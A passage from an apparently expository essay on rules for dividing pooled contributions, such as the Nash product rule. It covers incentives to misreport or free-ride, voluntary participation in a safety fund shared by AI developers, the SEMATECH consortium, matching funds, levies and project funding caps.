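Everyone is better off with the pool than without it, but each contributor would do better still by leaving while the other two stay. If all three left, they would be back at 1.9. This is the same free-rider problem that leaves public goods underfunded, except that here the contributors still spend their money on projects and only fail to coordinate.

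A pool can also leave someone worse off than having no pool. In the example with two contributors, contributor 2 gets a utility of 3 with the pool and 4 without it. Contribution incentive-compatibility doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees contributor 2 a utility of only 2, which is the 1 it gets from contributor 1's spending plus a gain of 1.

### Stronger promises

To remove the temptation to give directly, a rule would have to promise that each further dollar earns at least what a dollar to the contributor's favourite project is worth. Brandl and colleagues call this strong contribution incentive-compatibility, and proved that no efficient rule can offer it when there are at least three contributors and four projects. The three contributors with favourites worth 1.9 show why:

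1. An efficient rule can fund at most one of a, b and c. If it funded two, moving a dollar from each of them to x would give their supporters 2 in place of 1.9, and the remaining contributor would gain as well.
2. So when all three pay, at least two favourites get nothing. Suppose c is one of them.
3. Now suppose only contributors 1 and 2 pay. Again, at least one of their favourites gets nothing. Suppose it is b. Contributor 2 must still get at least 1.9 for its dollar, and only x can provide that, so x must get at least $1.90. (If a is the one with no money, the same argument applies to contributor 1.)
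4. Contributor 3 would therefore have a utility of at least 1.9 without paying. If it pays, the strong promise requires at least 1.9 more, or 3.8 in total. Because c gets nothing, all of this must come from x. But the pool contains only $3.

A promise to spend each contributor's money only on its favourites also conflicts with efficiency, as the earlier example with two contributors showed. Their different favourites, a and b, are each worth 1.2 per dollar to their supporter, and the shared project, x, is worth 1 per dollar to both contributors.

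Brandl and colleagues compare this situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating but both would be better off if they cooperated. With $1 each, the contributors' utilities are:

| | Contributor 2 funds x | Contributor 2 funds b |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor 1 funds x | 2 and 2 | 1 and 2.2 |
| Contributor 1 funds a | 2.2 and 1 | 1.2 and 1.2 |

Here too, an efficient rule can fund at most one of the two favourites, so at least one contributor's dollar has to go elsewhere.

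Based on computer experiments, Brandl and colleagues conjecture that the Nash product rule keeps a promise of intermediate strength. Under this promise, paying another dollar into the pool would raise a contributor's utility by at least as much as splitting that dollar among the funded projects in proportion to the utility it now gets from each. Contributor 2 gets half its utility from a and half from b, so the conjecture would guarantee it at least 2 from its next dollar, the average of its values for the two projects, 1 and 3.

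The strong and ordinary promises are identical if contributors only approve or reject projects, because every acceptable project is then a favourite. In that case, a contributor can't gain by leaving and giving directly, since the pool returns at least as much. Contributors are therefore tempted to bypass the pool only if they care about some acceptable projects more than others. This temptation matters most where direct gifts are easy. Residents of an apartment building may have no practical way to fund a courtyard garden alone, but a donor can give directly to a charity, and a company can give directly to a research group.

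### Gaining by misreporting

Contributor 2 can get the same utility of 4 without leaving the pool, by claiming that a is worthless to it. It doesn't even need to tell such an obvious lie. Under the Nash product rule, exaggerating its preference for b also works:

| Claimed value of b relative to a | To a | To b | True utility of contributor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times (honest) | 1.50 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
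| 5 times | 1.25 | 0.75 | 3.5 |
| 11 times | 1.10 | 0.90 | 3.8 |
| a is worthless | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.0 |

Because the product falls steeply when anyone's utility is low, a contributor gains by hiding how much it benefits from projects that others will fund anyway. Asking only for approvals doesn't prevent this. In the earlier example with four contributors who pay $1 each, contributor 1 approves a and b, contributor 2 approves a and c, contributor 3 approves b and c, and contributor 4 approves only c. If all are honest, c gets $2.56 and contributors 2 and 3 each have a utility of 3.28. But either of them can pretend not to approve c:

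| | Contributor 3 is honest | Contributor 3 drops c |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor 2 is honest | 3.28 and 3.28 | 2 and 4 |
| Contributor 2 drops c | 4 and 2 | 2.5 and 2.5 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Each gains by dropping c whatever the other does, but if both drop it, both end up worse off than if they had been honest. Contributor 4 loses the most, as its utility falls from 2.56 to 1.

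An organiser could try to deter such lies by denying contributors the results of any project they claim not to value. Contributor 2 would then lose by dropping c alone, since it would benefit only from the $2 spent on a. But in *Fair mixing*, Aziz and colleagues found that the Nash product rule can reward lying even with such exclusion. Exclusion also wouldn't work for openly published research.

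### Can any rule make honesty the best policy?

A rule is strategyproof if no contributor can gain by misreporting its preferences. A theorem Aanund Hylland proved in 1980 implies that, with linear utility and graded values, the only efficient and strategyproof rules are dictatorships, which spend the whole pool as one fixed contributor wishes. Greger (2025), in *Collective Choice from the Probability Simplex with Application to Donor Coordination*, describes the theorem as a conflict between efficiency, strategyproofness and fairness, and shows that the conflict disappears for one kind of complementary projects.

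The conflict remains even when contributors only approve or reject projects. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong conjectured this in 2005, and Brandt and colleagues proved it in 2021. With at least six contributors and four projects, no efficient and strategyproof rule can guarantee every contributor a utility above zero. Brandt's team found the proof with a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true at once. The proof works through 386 different combinations of approvals.

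In their 2023 slides, Brandl and colleagues give a much shorter proof for rules that ignore the names of contributors and projects. It needs only five contributors, who all pay the same amount:

| Contributor | Honest approvals | Approvals after contributor 5 lies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | a |
| 2 | a and d | a and d |
| 3 | a and c | a and c |
| 4 | b and c | b and c |
| 5 | a and b | b and d |

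1. If everyone is honest, swapping b with c and contributor 3 with contributor 5 changes nothing, so b and c must get equal amounts. Contributor 4 must get something, so these amounts are above zero. Contributor 5 doesn't approve c, so some of the pool goes to a project it doesn't want.
2. If contributor 5 claims to approve b and d, then c and d become interchangeable and must get equal amounts. If they got any money, the organiser could move c's share to a and d's share to b. This would help contributor 1 and leave everyone else's reported utility unchanged. An efficient rule must therefore give nothing to c or d.
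3. The whole pool now goes to a and b, which are the projects contributor 5 really approves. Its lie has paid off.

Under the Nash product rule, this lie raises contributor 5's utility from 4.35 to 5 if each contributor pays $1.

Since some lying is unavoidable, it matters how much a liar can gain. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026) proved in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* that nobody can more than double their utility by misreporting under the Nash product rule. The limit holds for graded values, even when further spending on a project brings diminishing returns. No rule that maximises a sum of the form f(u₁) + … + f(uₙ), where f has diminishing returns, has a lower limit. Under a rule that maximises the smallest utility, the greatest possible gain grows with the number of projects.

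They also simulated pools with ten projects and between 10 and 100 contributors, who paid equal amounts and reported which projects they approved of. Under the Nash product rule, in almost every case someone could gain by lying. With 100 contributors, the largest gain available to any of them averaged 11% to 18%, depending on how the simulation generated preferences. The liar would have to know everyone else's approvals to be sure of getting that much.

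### A few large contributors or thousands of small ones?

The limit on gains from lying also applies to a fund with three or four members, which these simulations don't cover. The proof extends to groups, so no group can more than double every member's utility by lying. The Nash product rule treats a company that pays $100 million like 100 identical contributors that pay $1 million each, so the company can't more than double its utility by lying either.

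Even with this limit, a lie can move a lot of money. Suppose the two contributors in the first example are companies that pay $100 million each. By claiming that a is worthless, the second company moves $50 million from a to b and raises its own utility by a third. If there were instead a thousand contributors of each kind paying $1 each, one of the second kind who told the same lie would move about $1.50 in a pool of $2,000. This would raise its utility by about 0.1%, which hardly justifies the effort of working out the lie.

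A small contributor can occasionally have a large effect by breaking a near-tie. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen construct such cases to show that the limit of 2 can't be lowered. In one, 901 contributors approve only project x, 900 each approve the same 30 other projects, and another 30 each approve x and a different one of those 30 projects. If one of these last 30 contributors stops approving x, all the money spread over the 30 projects goes to the one it still approves. Its utility rises by about 90%, although it paid less than a thousandth of the pool. But it would need to know about the tie, and few small donors would.

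Large companies can more easily find profitable lies. Each has only a few others to study, and what they publish and whom they hire reveal a lot about their priorities. With tens of millions of dollars at stake, it can also afford to pay someone to calculate which report would benefit it most. The others might notice if a company with a large team working on a problem claimed to have no interest in it, but they would struggle to prove that it had reported a three-to-one preference as five-to-one. Misreporting is therefore probably a greater danger with a few large contributors than with thousands of small ones.

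A small fund can avoid this problem by using the conditional utilitarian rule. When contributors report only approvals, the rule is strategyproof and contribution incentive-compatible, and it is always efficient with four or fewer contributors. However, contributors can't say which acceptable projects they prefer, and those with less popular tastes may do worse than under the Nash product rule.

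## Will developers join a fund they benefit from anyway?

Contribution incentive-compatibility doesn't ensure that companies will join a fund, because a company that values its own cash highly enough can still gain by staying out. Each of the four developers in the earlier example would rather keep another $1 million than add it to a fund of $30 million, even if all of it went to projects that developer liked.

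Brandl and colleagues largely avoid this problem by considering donors whose money is matched or already set aside, or who would otherwise pay it in tax. Brandt and three co-authors make a similar assumption in *Coordinating Charitable Donations*, and point out that people who redirect part of their income tax can't take that money out of the system. A developer, however, can keep its money out of a safety fund and spend it on computing power or salaries, or return it to shareholders.

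### The joining game

Suppose each of the four developers first decides whether to join. Those who join then choose the fund size that is best for them as a group and split the cost equally. As before, a fund of G million dollars is worth 10·ln(G) million to each developer, whether or not it pays. With k members, Samuelson's condition applied to the members alone is

k × (10/G) = 1, which gives G = 10k,

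so each member pays $10 million however many there are. Outsiders pay nothing, because once the fund holds $10 million, a further million is worth no more than a million to them. If nobody joins, the developers are back to deciding alone, with a fund of $10 million that they are assumed to share equally.

| Members | Fund | Net gain of a member | Net gain of an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 26.9 | – |
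| 3 | 30 | 24.0 | 34.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 20.0 | 30.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 13.0 | 23.0 |
| 0 | 10 | – | 20.5 |

(All figures are in millions of dollars.)

When a member leaves, its payoff changes from the member's figure in the table to the outsider's figure one row down. That payoff rises from 26.9 to 34.0 if it leaves a fund of four, from 24.0 to 30.0 if it leaves a fund of three, from 20.0 to 23.0 if it leaves a fund of two, and from 13.0 to 20.5 if it was the only member. Each developer therefore does better outside the fund, whatever the others do. So all four leave, and each ends up with 20.5 instead of the 26.9 it would get if they all stayed.

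### What if nothing happens unless everyone signs?

The developers could agree that the fund starts only if all four sign. A developer that refuses then gets 20.5 instead of 34.0, so each developer is better off signing.

This clause is weak because the other three developers would gain by ignoring it after a refusal. They get 20.5 each if they drop the plan, but 24.0 each if they go ahead without the fourth. A developer that foresees this will refuse to sign and expect to get 34.0.

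A clause that requires only three signatures is easier to believe. If one of three members left, the remaining two would get 20.0 each by continuing and 20.5 by giving up, so they would give up. The member who left would then lose 3.5, so all three stay. The fund reaches $30 million, three-quarters of the efficient size, and one developer pays nothing. But each of the four would like to be that developer, and the clause doesn't determine which one it will be. The result is also fragile, because the two remaining members prefer to give up by only about $0.6 million, and only if they expect all four developers to share the cost of the smaller fund.

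### How general is the problem?

*A Voluntary Participation Game with a Non-excludable Public Good* (Saijo and Yamato, 1999) analyzes a game in which the parties likewise decide whether to join before they settle how much to provide. It shows that, for some preferences, full participation is not an equilibrium under any procedure that treats identical participants alike and is efficient for those who join. Changing how the money is collected or the amount is chosen therefore can't solve the problem in general.

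That result assumed identical parties. Saijo and Yamato (2008), in *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms*, extended it to parties with different preferences and incomes who pay Lindahl's personal prices. One of the cases they cover has the same form as the four-developer example. Let party i value the fund at bᵢ·ln(G), and let B be the sum of all these b's. The fund is then B if everyone joins, and party i's bill is bᵢ. If party i stays out, the fund falls to B − bᵢ. Joining is worthwhile only if

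bᵢ × ln(B/(B − bᵢ)) ≥ bᵢ,

which requires B to be at least e (about 2.72) times B − bᵢ. Party i must therefore be paying at least 63% of the total bill. Two parties can't both do that, so at least one always prefers to stay out, however many there are and however their preferences differ.

These comparisons assume that everyone else stays in when one party leaves. A party might instead fear that others would follow. For identical parties, Saijo and Yamato worked out how many others would have to leave too before staying became the better choice. In a group of four, a party does better outside if it expects at most one other to leave with it. In a group of 10, it does better outside even if five others leave, and in a group of 100, even if 62 do. The fear that others will follow is therefore a stronger reason to stay in a small group than in a large one.

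An efficient procedure can even leave parties worse off than simple voluntary giving. Wakayama and Yamato (2019), in *Comparison of the voluntary contribution and Pareto-efficient mechanisms under voluntary participation*, look for the probability of joining at which each party finds joining and staying out equally attractive. In their example with two parties, each joins 95% of the time if members then choose the efficient amount, and 90% of the time if members simply give what they like. Both probabilities fall as the number of parties grows, but the one for the efficient procedure eventually falls below the other. If the public good is also valuable enough, the parties are better off on average with simple voluntary giving.

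### All-or-nothing projects

The economists Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson (1997) approached the same question through the Coase theorem, which holds that people with clear property rights, full information and no bargaining costs will negotiate an efficient outcome. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, they objected that if a negotiation is truly voluntary, people are also free to stay away. In their model, the parties either provide a public good in full or don't provide it at all, and the outcomes range from fully efficient to extremely inefficient.

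Suppose a shared testing facility costs $30 million and is worth $12 million to each of four developers. If three join the fund, they can pay for the facility and gain $2 million each. If one of them left, the facility would be worth only $24 million to the other two, and they wouldn't build it. Each of the three therefore has a reason to stay, and the facility gets built, which is efficient even though the fourth developer pays nothing. According to Nishimura and Shinohara (2006), the main difference between the two kinds of public good is that all-or-nothing goods have equilibria with efficient results, whereas goods that can be provided in any amount may not.

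Reaching the efficient equilibrium requires the developers to agree on who stays out. If they can't, and each joins with the same probability, they are indifferent between joining and staying out when that probability is 44%. At least three then join only 23% of the time, so the four usually fail to build a facility that is worth $48 million to them and costs $30 million. If taking part in the talks also cost each developer $0.2 million in staff time and legal fees, the only equilibrium in which all four behave alike would be the one where nobody joins. Dixit and Olson found that even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium of their model.

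One reply is that the parties can keep negotiating. Akira Okada defends the Coase theorem with a model in which players can pay each other and renegotiate any agreement that leaves someone out. If three of the four developers had a fund of $30 million, they could invite the fourth to join for $2.8 million and pay $12.4 million each themselves. The fund would grow to $40 million, the fourth developer's net gain would rise slightly above $34.0 million, and the others' would rise from $24.0 million to $24.5 million each. This outcome is efficient, but it rewards the developer that held out, so if all four expect such an offer, each has a reason to wait for it.

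In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen model contract negotiations and find that two parties always reach an efficient outcome, even if participation is voluntary. With three or more parties, every equilibrium is inefficient in some situations, because someone gains by staying out and benefiting from what the others agree. Two developers would therefore be more likely to agree on an efficient safety fund than four or five.

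### What people do when they can stay out

Laboratory results are more encouraging than the theory, at least for small groups. Hong and Lim's *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (2016) tested Dixit and Olson's game. Groups, especially larger ones, came closer to full efficiency than the theory predicts, but still fell short of it. Letting players talk beforehand did little to help them coordinate.

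In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009), players could form binding agreements, including ones that covered only part of the group. These agreements raised contributions, but players sometimes failed to form them. *The Detrimental Effect of Group Size on Institution Formation* (Detemple and Kosfeld, 2025) repeated the experiment with groups of 4, 8 and 12. Each player had 10 points, and the experimenters multiplied the points in a common account by 2.4 and shared them equally. Players first said whether they were willing to commit all their points. Those who were willing then voted, and the commitment became binding only if they were unanimous.

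In a group of four, the payoffs resemble those of the four developers. If all four commit, each gets 23 points. If three commit and the fourth gives nothing, the three get 17 each and the fourth gets 28. If nobody gives anything, each gets 10.

| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which a binding agreement formed | 41% | 15% | 11% |
| Proposed agreements that included everyone | 37% | 12% | 2% |
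| Agreements that went ahead when all but one player was willing | 44% | 12% | 28% |
| Average contribution, out of 10 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

The third row is relevant to the clause that requires every developer to sign. Three willing players could each have gained 7 points by going ahead without the fourth, but they did so only 44% of the time. About a fifth of players always voted against an agreement that let a few others stay out, and one such vote could block it. The threat to abandon the plan is therefore more credible than the payoffs alone suggest. If three developers went ahead 44% of the time, one that refused to sign would get 26.5 on average, slightly less than the 26.9 it would get by signing. The clause would make signing the better choice as long as the chance of the others going ahead stayed below about 47%.

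Resentment may help in other ways too. *Voluntary Participation and Spite in Public Good Provision Experiments* (Cason, Saijo and Yamato, 1999) compared American and Japanese players in pairs. The Japanese players were more likely to act spitefully in early rounds, even though they never met the same partner twice, and they eventually reached more efficient contributions than the Americans. In a later experiment of this type, reported in *Non-Excludable Public Good Experiments* (Saijo, Yamato and Yokotani, 2003), fewer players committed themselves to giving nothing as the rounds went on.

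A company's board would probably be less willing than a student to turn down a profitable fund out of anger at a free rider. But companies deal with one another for years, so they may refuse a bad deal now to discourage the next holdout. The experiments are reason enough to try the clause in a group of about four, but they give much less reason to rely on it in a group of eight or more.

### When competitors paid for shared research

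Competing companies have sometimes paid for research together despite these incentives. The best-documented case is SEMATECH, which 14 American chipmakers and the US government formed in 1987, when Japanese producers were rapidly gaining market share. The members accounted for 80% of US semiconductor sales, according to *DRAM Scam* (1992), a critical article in Reason.

Each member of Sematech owed 1% of its semiconductor revenue, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million (Irwin and Klenow, 1996, *High-tech R&D subsidies*).

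| Annual semiconductor sales | Dues | Dues as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 million | 2% |
| $500 million | $5 million | 1% |
| $1.5 billion | $15 million | 1% |
| $5 billion | $15 million | 0.3% |

The formula was hardest on small companies. Executives at several of them, including Cypress Semiconductor, said they couldn't afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more at SEMATECH's laboratory in Texas. Small members might also have had little say in the research.

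The companies together paid about $100 million a year, and the government matched their money. CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act* puts the Defense Department's original commitment at $500 million over five years, and the National Academies put the government's eventual total at about $850 million.

SEMATECH members LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced in January 1992 that they were leaving, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had moved away from developing advanced manufacturing processes and towards giving money to equipment makers. In 1991 about $130 million of its $233 million budget went to projects with equipment makers, up from under $30 million two years earlier.

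Their complaint was about how SEMATECH divided the pool, which is the problem the Nash product rule addresses. Because the rule's distributions are decomposable, at least the dues of a member that valued only process research would have gone to that research. This might have removed one reason to leave, but members would still have been tempted to let others pay.

Eleven of SEMATECH's 14 members stayed, far more than the joining game would predict. They had private reasons to stay besides the government's match. Intel paid about $17 million a year and believed that better production had saved it $200–300 million. Members also sent their own engineers to the laboratory, and several executives said technology spread most easily from person to person. Safety research may bring its funders fewer such savings, so a safety fund may keep fewer of its members than SEMATECH did.

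Irwin and Klenow also asked whether SEMATECH changed its members' total research spending. If it mainly committed companies to research they would otherwise have left to others, their total spending, including dues, should have risen by up to $100 million a year. If it mainly let them share work each would have done separately, total spending should have fallen. Using data on 71 firms from 1970 to 1993, they compared members with other US chip companies and estimated that members cut their spending by about $300 million a year.

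The evidence for this figure is not strong. The data covered only six of the 14 members, and companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from other firms in ways the analysis missed. The National Academies' *SEMATECH Revisited* describes the effect as small and only marginally significant. Irwin and Klenow also asked all current and former members how SEMATECH had affected their total research spending. Of the five that replied, three said it had made no difference and two said it had allowed them to spend less.

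Spending less is good for a company that wants the same discoveries for less money, but it is a worse result for a safety fund meant to increase total research. If developers treated their payments as a replacement for their own safety teams' work, a $40 million fund could add much less than $40 million to total research spending, although it would avoid some duplication.

Consortia also tend to favour work with quick results. SEMATECH spent about 80% of its research money on projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*. The chip industry funds longer-term university research through a separate body, the Semiconductor Research Corporation, but the National Academies note that industry has generally been less inclined to fund basic research. If AI developers have a similar preference, it would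 affect a safety fund under any rule that follows its contributors' values.

### Matching money

An outside funder, such as a government or foundation, can make joining cheaper. In the four-developer example, a member that leaves shrinks the fund from $40 million to $30 million and loses 10·ln(40/30), or about $2.9 million, so it will stay if its fee is lower than that. With fees of $2.8 million, the developers would pay $11.2 million together, and the funder would have to add $28.8 million, or about $2.57 for every dollar they paid. A one-for-one match like SEMATECH's would not be enough, because each developer's fee would be $5 million and it would still gain by leaving.

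The funder must also be prepared to withdraw money when a member leaves. If the funder paid its $28.8 million regardless, one departure would reduce the fund only from $40 million to $37.2 million. The leaver would lose about $0.7 million in benefits and save $2.8 million.

Even without an agreement on fees, a philanthropist does more by matching the developers' payments than by making a gift, which the developers would offset by paying less. With a one-for-one match, each dollar a developer pays buys two dollars of research. The developers then keep paying until 2 × (10/G) = 1, so the fund doubles to $20 million, of which they still pay $10 million.

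Matching fits the Nash product rule well. The organiser can count the matching funder's money as part of each contributor's payment. A one-for-one match then doubles every contributor's exponent but leaves their relative weights unchanged. It also doubles the guaranteed return, because a company that pays $1 million affects the pool as much as one that pays $2 million without a match. Joining would then be worthwhile for a company that values a dollar of its own cash at up to twice as much as a dollar spent on its least-liked acceptable project.

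A funder with its own priorities could instead join as an ordinary contributor and report its own values. The rule would still work, but the companies' guaranteed return would no longer double. A government that contributed half the pool would also have half the total weight.

New consortia can offer temporary discounts too. Natcast's *NSTC Membership Fees* (2024) planned to discount fees at a US semiconductor research centre by 66% in 2025 and 33% in 2026, with no discount in 2027. The largest research universities, for example, would have paid $16,500, then $33,000, then $50,000. Discounts let organisations find out what membership is worth before they pay the full price. But they do little about free riding if outsiders can use the results anyway, because members are tempted to leave again once they owe the full fee.

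### Conditional pledges

A company can protect itself from paying alone by promising to pay only if others do. The strictest version of this promise is the clause that requires all four developers to sign. The clause would be more credible if the other three found it hard to start a new fund after one refused. For example, the contract could return everyone's money after a refusal and forbid the signatories from forming a replacement fund for two years. The three could still cancel that ban if they all agreed, but any one of them could insist on keeping it.

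If pledges depend only on who pays and how much, the Nash product rule can divide the money as usual once they have taken effect. Pledges that depend on where the money goes are harder to combine with the rule. Conitzer and Sandholm designed a system that lets donors make offers conditional on how much others give and to which charities. Under the Nash product rule, each project's funding depends on all the payments, so such offers would make the payments and the distribution depend on each other. The proof that every further dollar earns a minimum return would no longer apply, because it assumes that the other contributors' payments stay fixed.

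### Results reserved for members

If the fund shares its results only with those who pay, a developer does better by joining. It gets 26.9 as a member, compared with 13.0 from its own research if it stays out.

But members have a reason to relax the restriction later. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, use the example of two families on an island who both want an electricity cable. If they buy a high-quality cable together, each gains 8. If one family refuses to take part, the other buys a cheaper, worse cable alone and then sells access to it, because it would lose money by refusing to sell. When they split the gain from that sale equally, the family that refused ends up with 10 and the one that bought the cable with 5. Each family therefore wants to be the one that refuses, and if one does, they both end up with the worse cable.

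In the developers' case, if three members had built a fund of $30 million, a latecomer that bought access for less than $7.1 million would do better than if it had joined at the start and paid $10 million. A members' contract could prevent this by pricing late access above the original fee. But if members would benefit from wider use of a safety technique, for instance because an accident at one company harms the others, they will be tempted to give it away.

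SEMATECH relaxed its restrictions on non-members within a few years. Equipment makers originally had to wait one year before selling non-members any machine developed with SEMATECH's help, and members had exclusive licences to its know-how for two years. Non-members and equipment makers objected strongly, and SEMATECH suspended the equipment rule in late 1991 and later dropped the exclusive licences. Members kept the right to buy new equipment first, which gave them a lead of six to nine months.

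A members-only fund can use the Nash product rule unchanged, because the rule already counts only contributors. But withholding results from non-members defeats part of the purpose of safety research, since the developers that stay out may be the ones that most need them. Giving members the results a few months early does less harm, but it is a weaker incentive to join and matters most when the results have enough commercial value to make the delay costly.

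### Compulsory levies

Dixit and Olson end by outlining a kind of coercion that restores efficiency. For a safety fund, a government could require every developer above a certain size to pay. Each payment could be a percentage of sales, as in SEMATECH's formula. Because the amount wouldn't depend on what companies say the research is worth to them, they would have no reason to understate their interest.

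Someone still has to choose the fee. The government could leave this to the developers by asking each to propose a fee and charging all four the lowest one proposed. A developer that expects everyone to pay the same g would propose the g that maximises 10·ln(4g) − g, which is 10, so identical developers would all propose the efficient amount. But if one of them valued the fund at only 5·ln(G), it would propose 5, which would halve the fund.

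Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, compared voluntary and compulsory participation in the laboratory. Few players joined a coalition voluntarily when it required members to do what was best for the coalition. When all players had to negotiate over a lowest common denominator, they often came close to the best outcome for the group. Compulsory participation seems to work even when the players decide how much to contribute.

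A levy suits the Nash product rule better than the other remedies do. It puts companies in the position of the Italian taxpayers in Brandl and colleagues' opening example, who must pay in any case and choose only where the money goes. Each company's levy becomes its exponent in the product, so the levy formula also sets each company's influence. A cap like SEMATECH's would give a company with $5 billion in sales the same weight as one with $1.5 billion. Decomposability would still matter, because a company forced to pay is likely to object less if its money goes only to projects it values.

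A levy reaches only the companies that a government can tax, so a developer in another country could still free ride. It also doesn't stop companies from misreporting their values. Companies that can't avoid paying may even try harder to influence where the money goes, since that is all they can still affect.

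## What happens when utility is not linear?

Linear utility doesn't fit many real projects. A research group can run out of people to hire, two projects may be worth little without each other, and half a building is useless. A project can also harm some of its contributors. The Nash product rule works much better in some of these cases than in others.

### When a project can use only so much money

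Many projects have a funding cap, the most money they can put to use. An organiser could choose the distribution with the highest product of utilities among those that keep every project within its cap. Kroer and Peters show with a small example that the rule then no longer protects groups. Three contributors pay $2 million each. Contributors 1 and 2 both value a shared project, s, which can use at most $3 million. Contributor 1 also values project a, contributor 2 also values project b, and contributor 3 values only project c. Each contributor gets a utility of 1 from every dollar spent on a project they value.

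| Distribution | s | a | b | c | Utility of 1 | Utility of 2 | Utility of 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest product without the cap | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 32 |
| Highest product with the cap | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Lindahl equilibrium with the cap | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 24.5 |

(Funding is in millions of dollars. All payments are equal, so leaving out the exponents doesn't change which product is highest.)

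If contributors 1 and 2 withdrew the $4 million they paid together, they could fill s and split the remaining $1 million between a and b. This would give each contributor a utility of 3.5 instead of 3, so the distribution in the second row is outside the core. It also isn't decomposable, because c gets $3 million although its only supporter paid $2 million. Kroer and Peters get the same failure with values of 10 and 1 in place of 1 and 0, so it doesn't depend on the zeros in the example.

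A project's score measures how fast the sum of logarithms grows as money goes to that project. In the third row, c scores 2/2 = 1, while a and b each score only 2/3.5 = 0.57, so moving money from a and b to c raises the product. Contributors 1 and 2 look well off because all of s counts towards each one's utility, although each paid for only half of it. This does no harm without a cap, because another dollar for s would help both of them, but when s is full, another dollar can help only one contributor.

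Kroer and Peters cite a proof of a limit on this damage. Even with caps, no group could use its own money to more than double every member's utility.

### A program that respects the caps

Kroer and Peters solve this by adding the caps to the program that they used to explain Cover's procedure. It chooses each contributor's payments, δᵢ(x), rather than the projects' totals, and without caps it gives the same distributions as the Nash product. The program maximises

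Σ δᵢ(x) × [ln uᵢ(x) + ln(δ(x)/δᵢ(x))],

where the sum runs over all contributors and their acceptable projects, subject to three constraints:

- Contributor i's payments add up to at most Cᵢ.
- The payments to project x add up to δ(x), which is at most the project's cap.
- No payment is negative.

The organiser first rescales each contributor's values so that every positive value is above 1. Otherwise the allocation with the highest sum might leave some money unspent even though a contributor could have used it.

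Kroer and Peters proved that, with caps, every solution is a Lindahl equilibrium in which no contributor can ask for more of a project than that project's cap. In the example, contributors 1 and 2 each pay $1.5 million towards s and $0.5 million towards their own project. Each faces a price of 1/2 for s and 1 for its own project. Both would like more of s at that price, but s has reached its cap.

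Fain, Goel and Munagala asked in 2016 whether there was an efficient way to find an equilibrium with caps. A computer can now approximate one as closely as the organiser likes. In tests on real votes about city budgets, the slowest case, a Warsaw vote with 14,897 voters and 134 projects, took just under 14 minutes. Cover's round-by-round procedure doesn't work as neatly with caps, and Kroer and Peters leave open whether a similarly simple one exists.

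With caps, there can be many Lindahl equilibria, and contributors care which one the organiser picks. Suppose two contributors pay $1 million each, both value a shared project that can use only $1 million, and each also values a separate project of its own. Every way of dividing the bill for the shared project is an equilibrium. If contributor 2 pays the whole bill, contributor 1 can spend all its money on its own project, which gives contributor 1 a utility of 2 and contributor 2 a utility of 1. The program divides the bill equally, so each gets 1.5. Kroer and Peters note that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their donations, often discuss cases like this, in which a charity has limited room for more funding.

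*Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* (Goel, Jiang and Zhou, 2026) describes the correction as a discount on full projects. In the example with three contributors, suppose each dollar spent on s counts for only 50 cents. The distribution (3, 0.5, 0.5, 2) gives every contributor a discounted utility of 2, for a product of 8. The distribution (3, 0, 0, 3) gives 1.5, 1.5 and 3, for a product of 6.75. Goel and colleagues study voters of equal weight who approve or reject projects with equal caps. They prove that suitable discounts exist if, for every group of voters, the projects that at least one member approves can absorb more than the group's share of the pool. The resulting distribution is in the core and solves the program that Kroer and Peters devised.

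Caps can also leave money unspent. Suppose two contributors pay $2 million each and have no projects in common, and the first contributor's only project can use just $1 million. The program then leaves $1 million unspent. Giving it to the second contributor's project would help that contributor and hurt nobody, but it would spend the first contributor's money on something the first contributor doesn't value, so an efficient distribution can't be decomposable here. Kroer and Peters give a condition that rules this out: each contributor's acceptable projects must be able to absorb everything paid in by that contributor and all others who share an acceptable project with it. The program then spends the whole pool, and the result is efficient and in the core.

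Nonlinear utility also removes the guaranteed return on each dollar, which is a more serious loss. In the earlier example, two contributors have $1 million each and a shared project can use $1 million. Suppose now that each values the shared project at 1.1 per dollar and their own project at 1.

1. If only contributor 2 pays, an efficient rule spends its money on the shared project. Contributor 1 gets a utility of 1.1 for nothing.
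2. Contribution incentive-compatibility requires contributor 1 to gain at least 1 by paying too, so it must then get at least 2.1. The same argument applies to contributor 2.
3. Their utilities would have to add up to at least 4.2. But the most that $2 million can produce is 3.2, of which 2.2 comes from the shared project and 1 from the rest.

So with caps, no efficient rule can be contribution incentive-compatible. Under the program, each contributor gets 1.6, so the second one to join gains only 0.5 for its $1 million. The other half of its money goes towards a cost that the first contributor would otherwise have paid in full. This is the free-rider problem again, and a better rule for dividing the pool can't remove it.

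### Diminishing returns in steps

The same program can handle projects whose returns diminish gradually. Suppose the first $10 million for a project is worth 3 per dollar to a contributor, the next $20 million is worth 1 per dollar, and anything beyond that is worth nothing. The organiser can treat the first two slices as separate projects, capped at $10 million and $20 million. Contributors may value these slices differently, as long as nobody values a later slice of a project more than an earlier one.

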